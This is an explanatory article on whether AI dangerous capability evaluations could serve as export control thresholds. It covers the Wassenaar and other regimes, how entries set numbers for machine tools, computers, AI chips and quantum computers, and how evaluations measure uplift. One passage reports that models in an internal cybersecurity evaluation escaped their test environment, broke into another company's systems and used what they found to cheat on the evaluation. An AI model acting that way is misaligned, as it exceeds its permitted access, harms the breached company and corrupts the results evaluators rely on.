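# Could AI Capability Evaluations Set Export Control Thresholds in Materials Science, Aerospace and Cryptography?

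## What are export control lists and dangerous capability evaluations?

An export control list is an agreed list of goods, software and technology whose export needs a government licence. Many entries set a numerical threshold. For instance, a machine tool may need a licence if it can return to the same position to within about a micrometre, while an ordinary workshop lathe needs none. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. These evaluations are only a few years old, whereas Western governments have kept shared control lists since 1950.

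### The four regimes

Most shared control lists come from four groups of states, called regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group. The European Commission traces most of the European Union's export controls to these four.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has the widest scope, covering conventional arms and dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Governments agreed to found it in the Dutch town of Wassenaar in December 1995. According to its secretariat, 42 states take part. They keep one list of military equipment in 22 categories and another of more than 1,000 dual-use items in nine categories. A Cold War body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), did similar work earlier. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes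 CoCom as a group of 17 states that restricted sensitive exports, mainly to communist countries, from 1950 to 1994. Wassenaar's controls are not aimed at a named adversary, and Russia is a member.

The other three regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them. The MTCR keeps the list for missiles, rockets, uncrewed aircraft and their parts. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has two sets of guidelines, one for nuclear exports and one for nuclear-related exports, according to a Commission memorandum that KPMG (2025) reproduced. The nuclear-related goods can look ordinary, and include certain industrial valves and crucibles. The Australia Group, which dates from 1985, coordinates controls against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Representatives of 42 countries and the European Union attended its 2025 plenary in Sydney, according to the chair's statement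 (Australia Group, 2025).

None of the four is based on its own treaty. The Wassenaar secretariat describes the group's decisions as "politically binding", which means that a government that ignores one breaks a political commitment but not a law. NTI describes the arrangement as a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, is a treaty. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the convention's organisation can send inspectors to any of its 193 member states, whereas Wassenaar can only coordinate policy and share good practice.

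Wassenaar states make every decision by consensus, so any one of the 42 members, which include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, can block a change to the list. Members cannot stop each other's sales, because each government decides its own licence applications. When one refuses a licence and reports the refusal, the others can still approve a similar export. The war in Ukraine has strained this system. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that the war was still affecting all four export control regimes in 2025, though they managed incremental updates to their lists.

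### From agreement to law

National law, or EU law in the European Union, turns the export control regimes' lists into legal duties. A company that ships a listed item without a licence therefore answers to the courts of its own country rather than to Wassenaar.

The EU does this through an annex to the Dual-Use Regulation that merges the regimes' lists into one. The regulation containing the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The EU itself is a member of only the Australia Group and an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so much of what it enforces comes from groups that its member states belong to but it does not.

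The latest update took nearly a year to get from the Wassenaar Arrangement into EU law. At their plenary in Vienna in early December 2025, the Wassenaar states revised their entries on ceramic composite materials, among others, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the Commission announced a matching change to EU law on 14 September 2026. The additions included ceramic composites reinforced with mullite, a heat-resistant mineral, which probably corresponds to the Wassenaar revision on ceramic composites. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then had two months to object. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 19 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from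 the trade software company AEB.

Britain does the same through its own laws, mainly the Export Control Order 2008 and a dual-use regulation inherited from the EU. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) collects the resulting controls in one document and marks each entry with a letter for the regime it came from: W for Wassenaar, M for the MTCR, N for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, and A for the Australia Group. Entry 2A101, marked M, covers radial ball bearings of a very high precision grade with a bore between 12 and 50 millimetres and similar limits on outer diameter and width.

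Some entries carry no regime letter, which by the document's convention means that they did not originate in a regime agreement. One of them, 1C513, covers certain powders of high-entropy alloys, which mix at least five principal metals in substantial proportions. A national list can therefore include items that the regimes have not agreed to control, even though most of its entries come from regime agreements.

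### Inside a dual-use list

The Wassenaar dual-use list sorts items by field first. Category 1 is special materials, Category 5 includes "information security" (mostly cryptography), Category 9 is aerospace and propulsion, and so on. The British and EU lists use the same nine categories and add a Category 0 for nuclear materials and equipment. Within each category, five letters then separate the kinds of item. Composite materials, in which strong fibres reinforce a surrounding material such as resin, appear under all five:

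| Letter | Kind of item | Example from the entries on composites |
|---|---|---|
| A | Systems, equipment and components | Structures and laminates made from certain high-performance fibres |
| B | Test, inspection and production equipment | Filament winding machines that coordinate three or more axes |
| C | Materials | Carbon fibres above a stated stiffness and strength for their weight |
| D | Software | Software for developing composites and laminates |
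| E | Technology | Information for developing or producing the listed materials and machines |

Export control lists cover a part's supply chain as well as the finished part, because a buyer could otherwise purchase the fibre and the winding machine, or the know-how to make both.

Entry 1.C.4 in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) is short enough to give in full. It covers alloys of uranium and titanium, and tungsten alloys with a matrix of iron, nickel or copper, if they meet every one of four conditions:

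- a density above 17.5 grams per cubic centimetre;
- an elastic limit, the stress beyond which the metal no longer springs back, above 880 megapascals;
- an ultimate tensile strength, the greatest pulling stress it can bear, above 1,270 megapascals;
- an elongation, the amount it stretches before breaking, above 8%.

Each of the four properties is a control parameter, a measurable property used to decide whether an item needs a licence. Each value is a control threshold. An item must meet all four conditions, so a tungsten alloy that meets the first three but stretches by only 7% falls outside the entry. An exporter can check this with a laboratory test or a supplier's data sheet, and two honest laboratories should reach the same answer. The figures come from the December 2022 edition of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. The lists now include amendments up to December 2025, and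 the date they take effect varies by state. The way governments choose a figure such as 17.5 is less clear-cut.

Software and technology have no physical properties such as density, so they are controlled differently. The British list defines "technology" as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods or software, with examples ranging from blueprints and manuals to formulae, algorithms and source code. An important qualifier is "required", which limits the control to the portion of that information peculiarly responsible for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance of a listed item. Instructions for making the alloy in 1.C.4 therefore take their threshold from the alloy. A method is controlled if it is what gets the metal past the four limits, but general advice on running a furnace is not. Because AI models also handle information, the software and technology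 categories, the last two letters of the table, are the natural place to look for a connection.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation tests

Most AI benchmarks measure whether a model can perform a task. A dangerous capability evaluation also assesses whether that ability could lead to harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm. A model may be impressively good at explaining uranium enrichment, for example, but a person who reads the explanation still has no centrifuges or uranium.

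CSIS uses the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money, materials, staff and access the actor can use to reach it. A state already has most of these resources and a novice has hardly any, and AI may supply some of what is missing. On this view, an evaluator has to specify the outcome and the actor before testing, then identify which bottleneck the model removes, how much it changes the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of the work, and which physical obstacles remain. CSIS also wants evaluators to ask whether the same ability helps defenders.

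Evaluations often measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. CSIS cites a study in which people without expert training wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. A separate trial tested models from mid-2025 with 153 participants in a real laboratory and found no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work. The studies measured different stages of the same process, writing a protocol and carrying out the laboratory work, so anyone who wants a single figure for "biological capability" has to decide which stage counts.

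Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. CSIS notes that scores vary substantially with the prompts, tools, time allowed and skill of the user. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough.

Developers run many of these tests themselves and use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are due. The tests are not always contained. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The episode was strong evidence that the models could hack, but it also spoiled the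 evaluation as a measure of that ability.

Governments also test models. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had exceeded expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. CSIS wants the center to coordinate other agencies and the national laboratories in designing tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model.

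Both developers and institutes began mostly with cyber attack and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The most likely reason for choosing CBRN is that one successful attack could kill a great many people, so even a small rise in the chance of one deserves attention. The reasons for choosing cyber attack are more practical. It takes place entirely on computers, and developers train models heavily on code because a machine can check whether code works. An evaluator can build a practice network and test whether the model can break into it. Safe tests for nuclear weapons are less direct and can measure little beyond what the model knows.

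### A number and a body of evidence

The results of such tests would be harder to use as control-list thresholds than the density of the tungsten alloy, which an exporter can check in an afternoon and which does not depend on the buyer. According to CSIS, the danger of an AI model depends on the model, the actor, the task and the surroundings together, so the same model can pose very different risks when used by a novice and by a state programme. The model is also a general-purpose system. The alloy entry covers one narrow family of metals, but a licence requirement on a model that helps to design alloys would also cover any other uses it has, such as drafting contracts or teaching French.

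Governments have already acted without a settled answer, for example through the June 2026 export controls on models from the AI company Anthropic. But controlling particular models is a different task from writing a general list entry that any exporter could apply to any model.

Materials science, aerospace and cryptography are good places to try the idea because their control lists already contain numbers. Materials entries use strength, stiffness and temperature, missile controls use range and payload, and cryptography entries use key length. Governments have already agreed on these measures, so evaluators would not have to invent their own definition of what matters. They could test whether a model helps someone reach a performance level listed as sensitive. That question is narrower than whether a model is "dangerous", and it has a published benchmark.

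These fields partly overlap with the ones that evaluators took up first. Missiles can deliver nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so a test of rocket design would be relevant to CBRN risk even if no question mentioned a warhead. Several materials entries come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Cryptography is related to cyber attack, but finding a mathematical weakness in a cipher takes different skills from breaking into a badly maintained server, and a model may be much better at one than the other.

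## How does a control list set a technical threshold?

Governments set the numbers on a control list by consensus, without a formula. One government proposes a number, technical experts from the other member states negotiate over it, and the regime adopts it if nobody objects. The Wassenaar Arrangement does this more often than the other regimes and has the most developed procedure.

### From a proposal to a law

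Only a government can submit a proposal to change a control list. The idea can come from a licensing officer who notices that companies keep misreading an entry, a defence ministry that spots a technology no entry covers, or a company whose foreign rivals sell the same product freely. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes a proposal form with thirteen sections, including the current and proposed wording, a technical justification and a suggested review date. Governments usually justify a new or wider control by describing a security need. The justification for a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, for instance, was that they were light and efficient enough for portable weapons that dazzle people.

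Governments upload their proposals to a secure system in early March. The secretariat then compiles the history of each entry, including the reasons for earlier changes. The Experts Group, which brings together the member states' technical specialists, meets for two weeks in June. It forms working groups for the harder proposals and polls every state on every proposal. Over the summer the states look for parameters and values that all of them can accept, partly in informal meetings. The Experts Group meets again in the autumn and passes agreed text to the December Plenary, the annual meeting that makes the final decision.

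The group handles about 60 proposals in an average year, according to Evans, and most of them modify existing entries. States can carry a failed proposal over to the next year, but under an unspoken rule its sponsor must withdraw and rewrite it after three years.

National adoption can take almost another year, in Britain as in the EU. In October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade told British companies to expect the changes that Wassenaar had agreed in December 2025, in *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, and they were due to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a repost of the updated notice. A proposal submitted in March 2025 would have taken about 21 months to reach British law. Some changes take about that long even after they are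 agreed internationally. The EU's November 2025 update implemented a missile control list dated 14 March 2024, according to the official *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

Governments can still control an item after a proposal fails. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), the EU's 2025 update also covered risks that member states agreed to address even though the regimes had failed to reach unanimity on them.

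### The selection criteria

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) contains the criteria for choosing dual-use items. Governments first adopted them in 1994, during the negotiations that led to the arrangement. An item has to be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. States should then evaluate it against four further criteria:

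- **Foreign availability.** Can buyers get the item from states outside the arrangement? If they can, a control may cost members' companies sales without keeping the item from anyone.
- **Effective control.** Can governments actually control the export? Customs officers can stop a five-tonne machine more easily than a file sent over the internet.
- **Clear and objective specification.** Can the entry describe the item so that exporters and officials agree on what it covers?
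- **Overlap.** Does another regime already control the item? If so, Wassenaar should normally leave it alone, unless its purposes require wider coverage or the two regimes have different objectives.

The criteria are not weighted. They do not define how much foreign supply is too much, and they give no method for converting military importance into a number of micrometres or megapascals. In practice, states use them to argue with each other, and a government that wants to remove an item usually argues that it fails one of them. At the December 2025 Plenary, for example, the Wassenaar Arrangement dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems because states no longer saw any military significance in them.

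Wassenaar also has two shorter lists, drawn from the main one, with stricter tests. The Sensitive List covers key elements that are "directly related" to advanced conventional military capabilities and whose spread would significantly undermine the arrangement's objectives. It should leave out materials and components in general commercial use. The Very Sensitive List contains items from the Sensitive List that are "essential" to the most advanced capabilities. The criteria for both lists call for threshold parameters "on a case-by-case basis", so the same kind of item can have one threshold on the main list and a tighter one on a shorter list.

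An item's position on the list affects how easily a company can export it. Governments may allow repeated exports of ordinary and Sensitive items under a general licence. For Very Sensitive items, the arrangement's non-binding guidance recommends a separate decision on each licence, consultation between government departments and, where necessary, a visit to the buyer. The United States allows exports of some Sensitive items under licence exceptions, but has promised to share as much information as possible about shipments to non-members. *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an archived US Commerce Department page, records that commitment. The UK government's list marks Sensitive items WS and Very Sensitive items WVS.

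### The parts of an entry

An entry contains more than an item and a number. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (2015) covers lathes, or "machine tools for turning", as follows:

| Part of the entry | Turning machines in the 2015 list |
|---|---|
| Item | Machines that turn metals, ceramics or composites and can take computerised ("numerical") control |
| Parameter | Unidirectional positioning repeatability, or how closely the machine returns to a position when it approaches from the same side |
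| Value | 1.1 micrometres or less on at least one straight-line axis |
| Further condition | Two or more axes that the machine can coordinate at once to cut a contour |
| Test standard | ISO 230-2:2014, from the International Organization for Standardization |
| Technical notes | Disregard measurement uncertainty; test an axis longer than 2 metres in 2-metre segments; report the smallest value |
| Exclusions | Among others, machines that can make only crankshafts, cutting tools, parts for jewellery or dental prostheses |

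The exclusions remove civilian products from the entry, and governments sometimes narrow them. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (1999) excluded every lathe specially designed to make contact lenses. By 2015 the exclusion applied only if the lathe's controller was limited to software for eye care products and the lathe did not use a vacuum to hold the workpiece. Governments may have worried that a very precise lens lathe could also cut other parts.

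The simplest entries set one limit. A deep-hole drilling machine, for example, needs a licence if it can bore deeper than 5 metres. Others, such as entry 1.C.4 on tungsten alloys, require an item to meet every condition in a list. A spin-forming machine, which presses rotating metal into shape with a roller, falls within the 2015 entry only if it coordinates at least three axes and its roller force exceeds 60 kilonewtons. Some lists include alternatives. A hot isostatic press, which squeezes parts in hot gas, is covered only if its heated chamber is at least 406 millimetres wide and it meets one of three conditions on pressure, temperature or the treatment of residues.

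A single limit can also combine properties. Entries on fibres use specific modulus, which is stiffness divided by weight per unit of volume, because aircraft designers need material that is both stiff and light. For coordinate measuring machines, which check the dimensions of finished parts, the limit varies with the length measured. Exporting a machine requires a licence if its maximum permissible error is no more than 1.7 + L/1,000 micrometres, where L is the measured length in millimetres. The limit is 2.2 micrometres for a length of 500 millimetres and 3.7 micrometres for 2,000 millimetres. A fixed limit would be too strict for long measurements or too loose for short ones.

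Other entries depend on what an item does or what its maker designed it for. The 2015 list covers robots that can process full three-dimensional images in real time to write or change their own programs, but sets no figure for how well they must do it. It also covers robots "specially designed" to meet safety standards for places where munitions might explode. A laboratory cannot measure a design purpose, so an official has to look at drawings, marketing material and customers.

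Software can have a numerical threshold too. One 2015 entry covers software that enables an electronic device to control a machine tool and coordinate more than four axes at once. This comes close to a capability threshold for software, and an exporter can check it by establishing whether the controller can move five axes together. The 1999 version also covered software for "adaptive control", which altered the machining instructions by measuring several physical variables and feeding them into a computing model. By 2015 the entry had dropped adaptive control but kept the axis count. The 1999 list also covered technology for building expert systems, an early form of AI, into machine tool controllers, but it gave no performance figure for them.

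### Machine tools: from accuracy to repeatability

Machine tools make parts for engines, missiles and weapons as well as for cars and pumps, and precision is one of the things that separates the sensitive machines from the rest. Between 1999 and 2015 Wassenaar changed its measure of that precision:

| Type of machine | 1999 limit: positioning accuracy | 2015 limit: unidirectional positioning repeatability |
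|---|---|---|
| Turning, two or more axes | 4.5 micrometres | 1.1 micrometres |
| Milling, three linear axes plus one rotary | 4.5 micrometres | 1.1 micrometres |
| Grinding, three or more axes | 3.0 micrometres | 1.1 micrometres |
| Milling or grinding, five or more axes | None: every such machine needed a licence | 1.1, 1.4 or 6.0 micrometres, depending on the length of the axis |

The two columns measure different things, so the fall from 4.5 to 1.1 does not make the control four times stricter. In the ISO test, a machine moves several times to each of a series of target positions while an instrument records where it stops. The average miss at a position is a systematic error, which the controller can correct once the builder knows its size. The scatter around that average is random, so a correction table cannot remove it. Positioning accuracy combines both kinds of error along the whole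 axis. Unidirectional repeatability leaves out the average miss and equals four times the standard deviation of the stopping points at the position where they scatter most.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 micrometres everywhere, and the average miss runs from 3 micrometres short to 3 micrometres long. Repeatability is 4 × 0.25, or 1.0 micrometre. To find the accuracy value, the tester extends each extreme of the average miss by two standard deviations and measures the distance between them, which is 3.5 + 3.5, or 7.0 micrometres. In 1999 a lathe with that result would have needed no licence under this entry. If the builder then loads a correction table that cancels the average errors, the accuracy value falls to 1.0 micrometre, well within the controlled range, although the lathe's metal parts and repeatability have not changed.

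The 1999 entry dealt with this by requiring the accuracy figure to include "all compensations available". An older EU list, reproduced by EU Monitor, defines the phrase as all feasible measures available to the manufacturer to minimise systematic positioning errors for that model. Competent engineers could disagree about what was feasible, and a builder that wanted to avoid needing a licence had a reason to claim that fewer measures were.

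The lists do not give a reason for the switch to repeatability, and Evans notes that Wassenaar restricts its working groups' reports. The arithmetic suggests the reason may be that repeatability depends mainly on the machine itself, and a builder cannot move it across the threshold by changing a correction table. With repeatability, officials also do not have to argue about what compensation is feasible.

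Wassenaar also relaxed part of the control. In 1999, any milling or grinding machine that could coordinate five axes needed a licence, however imprecise it was. By 2015, most five-axis machines needed one only if they were precise enough to meet a repeatability limit. Less precise machines had presumably become less important for weapons or easier to buy elsewhere, but the published entries don't show which.

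British law still uses unidirectional repeatability and the 2014 edition of the ISO standard for this entry. But a separate British schedule of other arms-related goods uses the older measure, positioning accuracy. It covers machine tools with an accuracy of 30 micrometres or better under the 1988 edition of the standard, so a machine builder may need figures for both parameters.

### A value the exporter can check

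The machine tool entry works because a company can find out before a sale whether it needs a licence, without testing every machine. The technical notes in the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2015 list let a builder measure five machines of one model and use their average for each axis as the model's "stated" value. If that value is above the limit but within 0.7 micrometres of it (up to 1.8 micrometres for a limit of 1.1), the builder should confirm it every 18 months, because changes in production quality could bring the model within the control.

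The test also needs stated conditions. Metal expands as it warms, and errors build up over distance, so workshops can compare results only if they follow the same rules. The entry on laser measuring systems, for example, requires the system to hold its performance for at least 12 hours at 20°C, give or take one degree. Wassenaar also needs a rule for doubtful results. For machine tools, it tells exporters to disregard measurement uncertainty, which is crude but gives every exporter the same answer from the same measurement. A machine measured at 1.0 micrometre therefore needs a licence even if its true value might be 1.2.

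Some equipment performs differently depending on how its user sets it up. For coordinate measuring machines, the 2015 list uses the most accurate configuration that the manufacturer specifies, including the best probe and the best environment, with all compensations available. AI evaluators face a similar problem with elicitation, so a control parameter based on a model's score would need a rule about whose best effort counts. Such a rule is easier to write for measuring machines, because the manufacturer publishes a specification and can list the probes that fit, whereas a model's users may discover better elicitation methods long after its release.

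A precisely defined parameter can still be hard to use. CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, invented its own measure of computer performance, and Evans describes how manufacturers had to make new measurements solely to find out whether their computers needed a licence. The ISO test has the advantage that export officials did not invent it, and builders and customers already have reasons to want a machine's repeatability figure.

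### The bargaining behind the numbers

A clear measurement does not make the threshold objective. Two governments can disagree about whether to set the limit for a lathe's repeatability at 1.1 or 0.8 micrometres, even when laboratories agree that the lathe's repeatability is 1.0 micrometre. Evans argues that the lists are "not objective", because state experts negotiate each definition with both security and trade in mind, and that calling a list objective mainly helps to keep its contents out of political debate.

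Commercial interests influence the process early. According to Evans, a state that proposes a change probably has an industry that makes the product, and it must consider how the new wording would affect industries in the other states whose votes it needs. Companies also have some leverage, because they may move production to a country with looser controls if their government ignores them. Campaign groups have less influence and no formal way to block a change.

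*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), a doctoral thesis, describes a continuing contest between seeing dual-use technology as a security problem for governments to control and seeing it as a question of what companies can sell. A threshold is a convenient way to settle that contest because governments can adjust a number in small steps. A state that wants to protect its manufacturers can ask for a threshold of 1.1 micrometres instead of 1.4 without arguing that machine tools are harmless.

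Some influences on a control list have little to do with security or trade. According to Evans, states have vetoed every change to a list in a given year to make a wider political point. Language also affects how entries are worded. In Russian translation, Wassenaar's entry on uncrewed aircraft also covered model aeroplanes, so members agreed on a note to exclude them. An entry on parachutes named both "rangers", an American term, and "paratroopers", a British one, until both were replaced with "parachutists" in a 2009 rewrite.

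States can also agree on a text while disagreeing about its status. A footnote in the 1999 list records that France, Russia and Ukraine regarded it as a reference list to help select goods. The same footnote in the 2015 list names only Russia and Ukraine.

Commercial interests affect control thresholds more for some technologies than for others. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reviewed its lists between 2010 and 2013, considered about 120 proposals and approved 54. Evans reports that commercial concerns never prevented agreement on a proposal during the review, and that the review removed few controls. Most goods specific to weapons of mass destruction sell in small quantities, so a tight limit costs national economies little. The dual-use goods that Wassenaar covers bring in far more money, and its members include direct competitors. AI models are widely sold commercial products, so negotiations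 over a threshold for them would probably resemble Wassenaar's more than the nuclear group's.

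## How do control lists keep up with fast-moving technology?

A threshold that governments spend a year negotiating may be out of date by the time it becomes law. This matters little for lathes, which improve slowly, but much more for computers and chips, where governments have sometimes had to replace the formula for measuring performance as well as the threshold.

### Computers: a rising limit and a new formula

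In the 1990s, export officials rated computers in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 1999 list covered any digital computer above 6,500 Mtops. The United States also set its own limits for sales to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. For civilian buyers in those countries, it raised the limit five times in six years:

| Date | US limit for civilian buyers (Mtops) |
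|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold rise, or a doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary processors were improving at a similar pace, so a fixed limit would soon have covered office equipment. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to run into an American export limit, so Apple made a television advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks.

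All five changes loosened the control. When governments are slow to loosen a control, exporters lose sales and licensing offices have to process many applications for harmless machines. A delay in adding a control is harder to correct, because changing the list later can't recover sensitive goods that have already left the country.

Raising the threshold did not fix the formula behind it, Composite Theoretical Performance. An exporter first multiplied a processor's operating rate by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the word length in bits of each operand. This factor is 1 for 64-bit arithmetic and two-thirds for 32-bit. For processors that shared memory, the exporter usually counted the fastest one in full and each of the others at 75%. If the processors were joined by data channels, each additional one tended to count for less, down to 30% beyond the 256th. Most of them counted for even less if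 the channels carried under 20 megabytes a second.

By 2005 this formula no longer ranked computers correctly, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs dual-use export controls for the US Commerce Department. The formula overstated the performance of machines built from mass-market chips compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. Some calculations required a manufacturer's confidential design details, and experts disagreed about the answer even with those details. The United States and Japan proposed a replacement in 2005, and the Wassenaar states accepted it unanimously. American exporters began using it on 24 April 2006, after 15 years with the old formula.

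The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is a weighted sum:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak rate at which each processor adds and multiplies numbers of at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second.

One of the bureau's examples is the Cray XT3, a supercomputer made of ordinary AMD processors connected by a special network. Each processor performs two operations per cycle at 2.6 billion cycles per second, or 5.2 billion operations per second (0.0052 teraflops). Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT per processor. A machine with 1,024 processors scores about 1.6 WT, roughly twice the 0.75 WT limit that applied at the time. A machine with 480 processors would have scored 0.749 WT, just below the limit.

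The score depends heavily on the network. Suppose a buyer puts 1,024 processors of the same speed into 256 ordinary four-processor servers and connects the servers by Ethernet. The score is only 0.00624 WT, because the rules do not add up computers joined by a standard network. Anyone could buy the servers and cables, so a control on the whole cluster would have been hard to enforce. But the exemption also covered machines that could do some of the same work as a Cray.

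The bureau wanted a single-number rating that was easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit. It chose peak speed over measured speed, even though it said better software can double a computer's performance on some applications. This sacrificed some accuracy, but exporters and officials did not have to argue about whose software counted. The bureau also rated each computer as shipped, so if the manufacturer later unlocked more speed for a fee, the exporter had to recalculate the rating.

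The limit went on rising under the new formula, from 0.75 WT in 2006 to 12.5 WT by 2015 and 70 WT by 2022.

### AI chips: designing around the limit

Adjusted Peak Performance suits scientific simulations, which need high-precision arithmetic. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of less precise calculations, mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic scores zero under the formula, however useful it is for AI. The A100, a leading AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can do 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second. That is about 6 WT at the ordinary weighting, at a time when the limit for a computer had reached tens of WT.

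On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced a separate control on AI chips without waiting for Wassenaar. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, found by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation;
- a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips.

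The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. By November, Nvidia had a version for the Chinese market, the A800, with the same processing speed but links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with its faster H100 to make the H800. That chip's processing score was more than three times the limit, but it fell outside the control, which covered only chips that met both conditions. Link speed mattered for training large models across many chips, but the maker could change it easily, much like the correction table on a 1990s lathe.

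The government took a year to respond. Its rule of 17 October 2023 dropped the condition on link speed and renamed the processing score total processing performance (TPP). Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. To stop buyers from wiring together many smaller chips, the rule added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more. A second tier, with somewhat easier terms for some destinations, covered chips with lower scores.

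Suppose two chips each have a TPP of 2,000. A chip measuring 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence, while one measuring 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and does not. A maker can get under the limit by using more silicon, but silicon is expensive. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so adding cheap, older planar circuitry does not lower the density.

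Nvidia designed around this version too. Its H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 minimum for one part of the second tier, and a density of about 2.9, under the 3.2 minimum for the other part. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters for running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 also needed a licence, then agreed within months to grant licences for it.

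In both rounds, the exporter could calculate the score exactly, and the score left out something buyers valued. A company with one very large market to protect can design a new product around a published number faster than a government can revise the number.

### Quantum computers: two numbers together

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. A control based on the number of qubits, the obvious parameter, would catch the wrong machines. Quantum annealers made by the Canadian company D-Wave have had thousands of qubits since 2020, but they search for good solutions to one family of problems and cannot run the general sequences of operations needed to break a cipher, for example.

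Error rates matter as well. A quantum program consists of small steps called gates, and the chance that it runs without a fault is (1 − e)ᴺ, where e is the error rate per gate and N is the number of gates. With 1,000 gates and an error rate of 1%, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. It rises to 37% at an error rate of 0.1% and to 90% at 0.01%. A small, accurate machine can therefore be more useful than a large, noisy one. A threshold based only on error rate would not work either, since two nearly perfect qubits can do almost nothing.

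The control that Britain, the United States and others adopted combines the two. It uses the average error of a C-NOT gate, a basic operation in which one qubit decides whether another flips:

| Working qubits | Licence needed if the C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
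| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The entry excludes annealers and counts only qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working". It covers larger machines even at higher error rates, probably because their users can use spare qubits for error correction.

Governments have not explained why the controls start at 34 qubits. They may have chosen that number because an ordinary computer can still simulate a machine of that size. A full simulation has to store 2³⁴ complex numbers. At 16 bytes each, they take up about 275 gigabytes, which fits in a large server's memory. Each extra qubit doubles the requirement, so 50 qubits would need about 18 million gigabytes.

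The table's steps produce some odd results. In November 2025, Quantinuum announced Helios, a machine with 98 qubits and a two-qubit error rate of 0.079%. By those figures it falls outside the control, because a machine with fewer than 100 qubits is covered only if its error rate is 0.01% or lower. With two more qubits and the same error rate, it would be controlled. A smooth curve would avoid that jump, as Wassenaar's sliding limit for measuring machines does, but a table is easier to apply.

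### Almost a year from Vienna to national law

The dates of the latest Wassenaar changes show where the time went on the ordinary route:

| Step | Date | Days after the Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar states agree the changes in Vienna | 4 December 2025 | 0 |
| European Commission announces the EU update | 14 September 2026 | 284 |
| UK government lays its regulations before Parliament | 3 November 2026 | 334 |
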